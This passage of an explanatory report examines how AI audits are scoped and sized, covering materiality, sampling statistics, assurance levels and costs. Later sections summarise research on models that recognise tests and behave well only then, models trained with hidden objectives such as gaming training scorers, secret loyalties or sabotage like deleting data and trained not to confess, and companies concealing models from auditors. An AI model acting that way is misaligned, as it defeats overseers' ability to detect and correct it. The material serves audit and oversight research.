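Company-wide audits are slow, and their results depend heavily on the auditor's judgement. The two most demanding kinds that Brundage and colleagues propose are not yet feasible. A narrow audit can start now, cost less and use the same procedure next year. Readers can also easily see whether the system passed.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, explains why narrow results matter in practice. Her report for the Center for Democracy and Technology divides the spectrum from exploratory to specific work into four degrees of breadth. For a hiring tool, they might look like this:

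| Breadth | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Lets job-seekers and testers look for any kind of harm |
| Structured | Works through a fixed list of possible harms |
| Focused | Investigates one harm, such as whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants |
| Specific | Calculates one figure, such as the ratio of selection rates |

A specific result can trigger a specific consequence, such as a sales ban or an order to fix the tool. Exploratory findings are easier to dismiss as unscientific, and outsiders struggle to judge whether the assessors looked hard enough. Broad audits are also vulnerable to a company's influence. Bogen points out that an institution exploring its own product is largely free to avoid topics that would embarrass it.

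Bogen also rates assessments by independence, and a highly independent assessment may still be narrow. A company's own testers have little independence but may search for any kind of harm before a release. New York's hiring audits measure only one thing, although outside firms conduct them. In her talk on the auditing ecosystem, Bogen called these audits excellent for comparing organisations. She expects assessors to narrow their questions as they become familiar with a system, but warns them against settling on a metric too early.

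Whether audit results should be comparable across companies depends on the audit's purpose. Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a forum post that comparable results help put pressure on companies, but can make them less willing to share private information. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies in its pilot. A business choosing between two suppliers would have learned more from a narrower, standardised test.

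The claim that narrow audits are cheaper needs a qualification. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three kinds of audit that a developer's own audit department could carry out. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board. The paper rates each kind on how quickly its conclusions go out of date, what it costs and how much it delays releases:

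| What auditors examine | Loss of validity | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities and behaviour | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slow | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slow | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons are sensible. Testing a model takes scarce specialists, and a new way of tricking it can undermine the result within weeks. Ordinary auditors already know how to check whether a safety committee met and whether anyone overruled it. An audit of governance may therefore be cheaper than an audit of one model, even though it concerns the whole company. The cost of an audit depends mostly on whether the question is narrow and can be answered with existing methods.

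Governance audits cannot replace tests of models, since a well-run committee can approve a dangerous release based on a bad test. Gomez and colleagues see the combined audit as the most resilient because a weakness in one layer may show up in another. For example, an auditor who found that a filter was failing could ask why nobody had told the board.

Several narrow audits can add up to broad coverage, and Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may specialise. But narrow audits will miss problems that arise between the parts, like the fraudulent payment, unless someone is assigned to look for them. If the developer alone chooses which audits to commission, it can also leave out any it expects to fail.

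### Who decides the scope?

The law sometimes decides what an audit must cover. New York's hiring law left out disability, so an auditor who follows it need not look for discrimination against disabled applicants. A National Academies publication records that advocates asked why disability was omitted. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Illinois also limits its compulsory audits to one section of its Act.

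Where no law applies, the developer usually has the most influence over what an audit covers. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Two of the projects OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 differ greatly in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent only on the quality of the internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception after a model's main training. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, including when OpenAI uses them internally. Good results from both projects would not show whether the model weights are secure against theft, which neither project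 examines.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the right mix of assessments depends on how close a model is to having dangerous abilities, how the developer will deploy it, what expertise the developer has and which risks cause concern. These are good reasons to vary an audit's scope. But the developer knows most of these facts before anyone else, so in practice this approach lets the developer decide.

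Internal auditors have a more orderly procedure, which outside auditors could borrow. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors study the organisation, assess its risks and draw up an "audit universe", a list of everything they could examine. The head of internal audit then proposes a plan that puts the greatest risks first, and the board approves it. If an outside auditor published even a shortened audit universe, readers could see what nobody had examined.

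Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope of an audit partway through, because no list of what to cover is complete. An auditor reading a chatbot's logs might find that it sends difficult questions to a second model that the contract does not mention. With a fixed scope, the auditor would have to ignore that model, and the developer would have an incentive to leave its riskiest systems out of the contract. But developers have good reason to worry that an auditor with unlimited powers could run up costs, delay a release or demand secrets unrelated to safety. The contract could name the discoveries that allow the auditor to widen the scope, such as an unlisted model or an unreported incident. If the developer still refused, the auditor could at least say so in the report.

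### What can an auditor leave out?

Auditors cannot examine everything, so they decide what to leave out by considering what matters to the people who rely on the report. This test is called materiality. Financial auditors often start with a threshold, such as 5 per cent of a company's profit before tax, and then consider whether smaller errors matter for other reasons. AI auditors have no accepted threshold to start from.

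The amount of use is a tempting substitute, but it can be badly misleading. Take a public chatbot with 10 million conversations a day and an internal agent with 1,000 sessions a day. In both, one use in 10 million goes seriously wrong. A failure of the chatbot costs $10,000 on average, whereas a failure of the agent, which has access to the company's most sensitive systems, costs $1 billion. The expected daily losses are

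- chatbot: 10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × $10,000 = $10,000
- internal agent: 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000.

The agent accounts for about one use in 10,000 but ten times the expected loss. An auditor who left it out because hardly anyone used it would miss most of the risk. In practice, auditors rarely know such probabilities, but they can still ask what a system has access to and what the worst thing it could do is. They also have to consider small problems in combination, because ten minor weaknesses in access controls may together give an intruder a way in.

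What counts as material also depends on the reader. An insurer may care most about a billion-dollar accident, and a parent about whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. It depends on timing too. Buck distinguishes between asking whether a company handles today's risks and whether it is ready for later ones. Today's risks may look trivial until shortly before they become severe, but an audit of readiness depends on disputed forecasts. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months of its report, so an auditor who judged them immaterial in March could not safely assume the same in December.

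Such decisions are subjective even when the auditor is careful. METR let the companies remove private information from its public report, and mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this was a judgement call. Readers can accept such a judgement more easily when the auditor explains it, as METR did.

### When readers take a narrow opinion for an endorsement

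Accountants have long struggled with an "expectation gap". Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI audits are open to the same misunderstanding. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a limited audit: in three weeks, with access only through the developer's programming interface, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A newspaper or an advertisement might shorten this to "independent auditors found the company's AI safe". That version omits the time limit, the restricted access and the words "reliably" and "novel", and it applies a finding about one system to all of the company's AI.

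METR (2026) set out to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled a set of software tasks. It listed the access OpenAI had given it and disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post. A customer who heard only that METR had evaluated the model might assume that METR had also approved OpenAI's security and release decision. Developers have little reason to correct this mistake. Apollo Research tried to prevent it by securing the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

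Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to state those limits. An audit card would describe who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Part of a card for an invented chatbot might read:

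| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.1 with its public filters; no internal models and no review of how the company protects the weights |
| Goal | To find out whether an untrained customer could get useful help with a cyberattack |
| Type of test | What the system can do, not what it tends to do |
| Resources | Four testers, three weeks, the same access as a customer |
| When to stop relying on the result | After further training, a new tool or any loosening of the filters |
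| Next test | Within six months, or sooner if one of those changes occurs |

To see how close existing reports came to this, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. All 20 gave at least a general outline of their procedures, and 18 mentioned limitations, ten of them only minimally. Only seven specified the resources the evaluators had, such as time, computing power or level of access. Three gave details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but these details mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model, not the main evaluators. None stated what would make its results obsolete, so readers could not tell from the reports when to stop relying on the results.

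The survey measured how fully the reports described their work, not how good the work was. A report that stated it had no outside review and explained why could earn full marks for that item. The sample is small and ends in early 2025, so practice may have improved since. Cards also take time to write, and a dishonest auditor could fill one in falsely.

An audit's stated limits will help only if people read them. Some of the ten experts interviewed for the same paper said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level. Auditors should therefore put the most important limits in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that anyone quoting it would have to remove them deliberately.

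## How much testing is enough to support a conclusion?

After settling the criteria and scope, the auditor has to decide how much evidence to collect. Accountants start from an acceptable chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, and statisticians can calculate how many tests are needed to stay within it. The calculation is simple, but it depends on conditions that tests of AI systems often fail to meet.

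### Working back from the risk of being wrong

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a favourable conclusion although a serious problem exists. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, sets out what it consists of in PCAOB's *AS 1101*:

- Inherent risk is the chance of a serious problem before the company applies any controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent the problem or catch it in time.
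- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it as well.

Multiplying them gives the formula

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose an auditor is looking for a flaw that lets a chatbot reveal customers' data, and wants an audit risk of 5 per cent. The auditor cautiously sets inherent risk at 100 per cent. If the company's controls would catch such a flaw half the time, control risk is 50 per cent, and detection risk can be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 10 per cent. If the auditor cannot rely on the controls at all, detection risk can be no higher than 5 per cent. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, has the same two figures in a table.

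The auditor can change only detection risk, by doing more or better work. Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, and the auditor may assess control risk at below 100 per cent only after testing the controls.

The PCAOB warns that the formula leaves out some factors and that its inputs are matters of judgement. This is a bigger problem for AI than for accounts, because auditors have little experience of how often a developer's controls work. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) adds a criticism from researchers and practitioners that multiplying the risks treats them as independent, when they often are not. Suppose a company's filter would miss 50 of 100 possible flaws, and the auditor's tests would miss 10. If the two were independent, about 5 flaws would escape both. But if both are weak in the same rare languages, the filter may also miss all 10 flaws that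 the auditor misses. Audit risk would then be 10 per cent, twice the target.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

To turn detection risk into a number of tests, suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p and the auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants to know which failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, with only a 5 per cent chance:

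(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but if it were above 3/n, at least 95 per cent of such sets of n tests would include a failure.

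| Clean tests | Failure rate ruled out | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Whether 1,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on how harmful each one is. A company could tolerate 1,000 rude replies, but not 1,000 usable sets of instructions for making a nerve agent.

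Accountants already work this way. According to the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of items may be satisfied by a sample of 60 items with no errors. Dividing 3 by 60 gives the same 5 per cent. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accountants' professional body, also covers samples that contain errors. For a sample of 300 items, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.0 per cent with no errors, 1.6 per cent with one and 2.1 per cent with two.

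AI companies can easily set a limit and then run too few tests to check it. One of the invented developers discussed earlier promised not to release a model if expert testers got help with a nerve agent in more than 1 of 200 attempts. If the testers made 200 attempts and got no help, the true rate could still be 1.5 per cent, three times the limit. They would need to make about 600 attempts without getting help to rule out a rate above 1 in 200.

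Relying on company controls that catch half of all problems reduces the number of tests an auditor needs by less than a quarter. Such controls let the auditor accept a detection risk of 10 per cent instead of 5, which changes the 3 in the rule to 2.3, because ln 0.10 ≈ −2.3. The auditor then needs 2,300 clean tests instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Requiring a perfect run can also lead auditors to reject good systems. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 uses and the system fails only once in 10,000. It would still fail at least one of 3,000 tests about 26 per cent of the time. The auditor could instead run about 4,750 tests and allow one failure. This would give the same protection against accepting a bad system, but would wrongly reject the good one only about 8 per cent of the time.

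### Checking a list

Sometimes the auditor has a list of things to check instead of an endless stream of uses. Suppose a company has installed a model in N = 200 customers' systems, and d of these lack a required filter. The auditor checks n of them at random. Any one faulty installation has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the auditor accepts a probability β of missing the fault entirely, then

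(1 − n/N)ᵈ ≈ β, so n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

With β at 5 per cent, the numbers are:

| Faulty installations among 200 | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52 |
| 5 | 91 |
| 2 | 156 |
| 1 | 190 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed, since an exact calculation gives 51 for ten faulty installations. The length of the list matters little if the share of faulty installations stays the same. With 100 faulty installations among 2,000, the auditor needs 59 checks.

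Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but can easily miss a fault that occurs only once. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling, and to sample the rest. Someone auditing an AI system might examine every agent that can access the model's weights and sample the ordinary customer installations.

Two of the board's other rules also apply well to AI audits. First, a sample of recorded items cannot reveal unrecorded ones, so an auditor who samples from the developer's own list will never find an unlisted installation. The auditor could draw the sample from billing or computing records instead. Second, when testing controls, the auditor should normally count an item as a failure if they cannot examine it, for example because the logs are missing.

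The check also has to work. If it reveals a missing filter only half the time, an auditor who makes 190 checks has about a 48 per cent chance of finding a single faulty installation, rather than 95 per cent. Accountants call the risk of missing a fault in this way nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

### How nuclear inspectors agreed on their goals

The sampling formula can be used only after someone has chosen d and β. Nuclear inspectors choose both before they visit a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's training lecture *IAEA Sampling Plan* (2017) describes the agency's goal as "timely detection" of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material.

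The standard text for safeguards agreements left such terms undefined, much as recent AI laws do. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical experts advising the agency spent several years on the problem and proposed numbers in 1977. It decided four things needed a number: the amount of material, the time available to detect its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

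The IAEA now defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The time available for detection depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel.

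Such numbers determine how much checking inspectors must do. If a store had 200 containers, each holding 1 kilogram of plutonium, a state could get a significant quantity by emptying eight of them, so d = 8. Inspectors would need to check 17 containers for a 50 per cent chance of detecting this, and 63 for a 95 per cent chance. But the state could instead take 40 grams from every container, and inspectors who looked only for empty containers would then find nothing, however many they opened. Inspectors therefore consider a range of ways to divert the material, and plan around the one they are least likely to detect.

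A 50 per cent chance of detection, which the IAEA gives as an example for one type of inspection, may be enough. Two independent inspections of this kind would give a 75 per cent chance, and a state that fears discovery may not try to cheat. AI auditors can rely on deterrence only for deliberate wrongdoing. A model that has accidentally learned to delete files will not stop because an audit is coming, so auditors need a higher chance of finding accidental faults.

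AI has only part of such an agreement. The thresholds for casualties and damage in Illinois's definition of a catastrophic risk resemble a significant quantity. But lawmakers didn't specify how likely an audit should be to detect a failure to control such a risk, or what rate of false alarms is acceptable. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work at the same company and both claim to have done enough.

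### Tests are not random draws from real use

The rule of three gives the failure rate in real use only if the tests are a random sample of that use. Auditors usually write their own tests or have another model write them. They will see more failures than ordinary users would if they choose especially difficult requests, and may see fewer if they test only in English.

Even a true random sample would go out of date, because people search for failures. A strangely worded request that defeats a model's safeguards might occur once in a billion conversations this week, but thousands of people may use it next week if somebody publishes it.

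Failures also cluster. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests by rewording 30 dangerous requests 100 times each. If the model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others too, so the tests are not independent. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even with ρ at only 0.1, the 3,000 tests are worth about 275 independent ones. A clean run would then rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 90, not 1 in 1,000. If ρ were 1, the tests would be worth only 30.

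Plant-health inspectors face a similar problem because insects gather in one part of a shipment. The North American Plant Protection Organization's manual *Risk Based Sampling* has separate sampling methods for small lots, large lots and pests that cluster. AI auditors could at least report how many distinct situations they tested, as well as the total number of tests.

The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of an auditor's tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them are informative, so the auditor can at best rule out failure rates above 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, its passes are no evidence of how it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

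Auditors could avoid this by sampling real conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing random conversations does not let auditors anticipate new problems. A random sample of last month's logs is the best basis for estimating that month's failure rate, but auditors can't use it to predict what a model will do with a tool it hasn't yet received.

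### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Running 3 million tests is expensive, and most auditors can't run 3 billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to get more information from each test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once has some small chance of succeeding if it is sent again. The researchers estimated this chance for each request instead of recording only whether a single attempt succeeded.

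They then looked at the most dangerous requests in a sample and extrapolated. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds about once in 9 million tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds about once in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these chances are −16 and −8, so the logarithm halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be −4 for the worst of 10,000 requests (a chance of about 2 per cent) and −2 for the worst of 100,000 (about 14 per cent). The developer could predict that somebody among 100,000 users will find a request that works about one time in seven, even though no test has yet succeeded.

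In the study, the researchers fitted the pattern, a straight line on a suitably transformed scale, to the ten highest values in each sample. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on the whole sample. But the average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong.

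Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75 per cent of the cases in this test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

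The study also shows why an auditor should not look only for a single reliable attack. If every request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, a person who sends 100,000 of them is almost certain to succeed at least once, even though each request looks harmless when tested alone.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, so a forecast for billions of uses would rely on a pattern that nobody has checked at that scale. The method extends the rule of three to rarer failures, but they drew the small samples and the large sets from the same source, so it has the same weakness when real users behave differently from testers or adapt to the model's defences. An auditor could use such a forecast to justify further testing or stronger safeguards, but a reassuring forecast is weak support for a favourable conclusion.

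### Results depend on how hard the testers try

An auditor testing for a dangerous ability needs to know what the model could do for someone determined to use it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much giving up too soon matters. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They also had the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs, they told the models whether each answer was correct.

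The average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 varied widely:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
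| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The figure for FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so each one shifts the score by about 8 percentage points. They also counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, which overstates the ability of a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This matters less in cybersecurity, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked.

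Cybersecurity results are also the most worrying for auditors. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so even that budget was too small to show their limit. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones did. An auditor who keeps last year's budget to compare results fairly may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

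More effort does not always improve an AI system's test score. In *InfoOrgBench* (November 2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, a higher reasoning setting changed GPT-5.6 Terra's average score by −1.0 points, which is consistent with no effect. The setting used only 12 per cent more tokens, so the experiment does not show what ten times as many would do. Using the correct answers to choose the best of three runs added 4.5 points, but combining the runs without those answers added almost nothing.

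*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a property of a particular combination of model, tasks, tools, available information and budget, not of the model alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the same point about academic research, and cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, the way a model's abilities were drawn out mattered much more than the model's version.

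The criteria for an audit should include a budget for testing, such as the number of tokens a model can use per task. Suppose a company's policy requires extra security if a model can solve 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 15 per cent with 1 million tokens per task and 30 per cent with 50 million. Both results are correct, so unless the policy specifies a token budget, the company could choose the result it preferred. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across the full range of budgets, since scores at high budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could do and scores at low budgets indicate what almost anyone could do.

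### Searching for a planted fault

Auditors can measure their detection risk by looking for a problem that someone else has deliberately created. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal of getting high scores from the automated scorers used in training, even where those scorers rewarded the wrong behavior. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not.

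This suggests that access matters, but only one team was in the restricted group, so the difference could also have come from skill or luck. The researchers could not simply repeat the game, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again, and expert auditors are scarce.

AI agents can play repeatedly without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The first played the same game with access to training data and to tools for examining the model's internal workings. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs and often failed because it settled on an early idea and stopped considering others. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If runs were independent, with a 13 per cent chance of success each, 22 runs would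 include at least one success 95 per cent of the time. But copies of one agent may make the same mistakes, and someone still has to recognise which of their answers is right.

The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and 88 per cent of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out. Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop the first agent and to test it, so that agent's success rate may overstate its ability.

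In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of a Claude model. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not trained them to hide it from an auditor. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

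Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage the company, but this evidence did not show up in its summaries or average scores. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. An auditor who reports only averages can therefore miss a serious problem that the tests have already uncovered.

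The method caught all three saboteurs, but three is too small a sample to show that it is reliable. A method that catches each saboteur only 37 per cent of the time would still catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not try to hide what they were doing.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used far more models and made them harder to catch. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, in 56 versions of an open model and trained all of them not to confess when asked. An investigating agent then examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and slightly more than half the time with the best tools. The agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours and was counted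 as successful if any was right, so a stricter test would have produced lower figures.

The most successful tools used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts, rather than examining the audited model's internal workings. Tools that examined those workings helped mainly with easier targets, although in some models one of them raised the detection of a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent. These results complicate the lesson of the earlier game, in which the teams with deeper access won. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often underused good tools, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from their evidence, so deeper access helps only if the auditor can use it well.

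These success rates give a detection risk for the accountants' formula. An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour half the time has a detection risk of 50 per cent. If inherent risk is 100 per cent, an audit risk of 5 per cent would require a control risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 10 per cent, so the developer's own controls would have to catch nine out of ten such behaviours. Real hidden behaviours may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and a human expert may do better than these agents. But an auditor who wants to claim a detection risk of 5 or 10 per cent for hidden behaviour would need much better results than any of these agents has achieved on its own.

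## How deep should an audit go, and how often should it be repeated?

Deeper access, more testing and more time make an auditor less likely to miss a serious problem, but they also cost money. A developer that replaces its models every few months will soon need another audit, which adds to the cost.

### Four levels of assurance

Accountants use only two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. At each higher level, auditors keep the access they had at the levels below and gain more.

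| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through the developer's programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some red teaming; interviews about who is responsible for what |
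| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of important systems; samples of training logs; records of computing power, incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for deliberate underperformance; checking that customers get the model the auditors examined |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Continuous automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them; accounting for computing power |
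| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; buildings and staff at short notice | Several independent audit teams; checks on the chips themselves, including destroying some to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers |

Suppose a developer says it released a model only after expert testers had failed to get the model to help with a nerve agent. At AAL-1, auditors would read the test report and question the model themselves. They would probably notice if the model gave dangerous help in standard tests, but they would largely take the company's word that its tests happened as described.

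AAL-2 auditors would repeat some of those tests and read the records of the release decision. They could discover that the company had reported only its best results or skipped a step in its own procedure, but they could still miss a second model the company had never mentioned. AAL-3 auditors would look for that model by comparing the company's total computing power with the training runs they knew about. AAL-4 auditors would check the hardware in case the company had forged those records.

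The two lower levels can therefore reveal mistakes and carelessness, but are much less likely to reveal fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, unless somebody has compromised the monitoring equipment or several parties are colluding. Even at AAL-4, auditors could miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of. Brundage and colleagues have AAL-4 in mind for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

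A high level of assurance does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor can be highly confident that its safeguards are poor. AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields, but Brundage and colleagues include it because a few weeks of outside testing still provide better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

### What the levels cost, and whether they exist yet

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. Automation might lower these costs, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the consequences of missing something get worse.

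In January 2026 the same paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately, with early pilots complete. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by early to mid-2026 if people invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Auditors have since met some of the requirements for AAL-2. METR's study of rogue deployments went beyond AAL-1 because it covered four companies' internal models, and Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 requires a broader look at company practices than either project provides, and Krywko found that auditors still had no agreed standard to follow in September 2026. The forecast for AAL-2 therefore looks somewhat optimistic. The later forecasts are more doubtful because they depend on less mature technology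 for tracing computing power and verifying chips.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer at the frontier, which they define as within a year of the best available systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best. They think prescribing much more now is neither desirable nor realistic, because the right level depends on many things, including how much harm a wrong conclusion could do, how strongly a company is tempted to cut corners and what the audit costs. They would rather the thresholds change as evidence accumulates.

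This caution is reasonable for a research paper, but it leaves auditors without an answer when they write a contract. Illinois's law does not set a depth either, so developers and their auditors will have to choose one.

### An illustration of the economic choice

In principle, a developer should keep paying for more auditing until another dollar reduces the expected harm by less than a dollar. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the calculation. Suppose that a system has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cost $1 billion if nobody found it. Without an audit, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million. Suppose also that each $1 million of auditing halves the chance of missing the flaw, and that the developer can fix whatever the auditor finds. If the developer spends e million dollars, the total expected cost in millions is

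e + 50 × 2^(−e).

| Spent on auditing ($ million) | Chance of missing the flaw | Expected loss remaining ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 10.05 |

The total is lowest where the last dollar of auditing saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

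50 × ln 2 × 2^(−e) = 1, so 2^e ≈ 34.7 and e ≈ 5.1.

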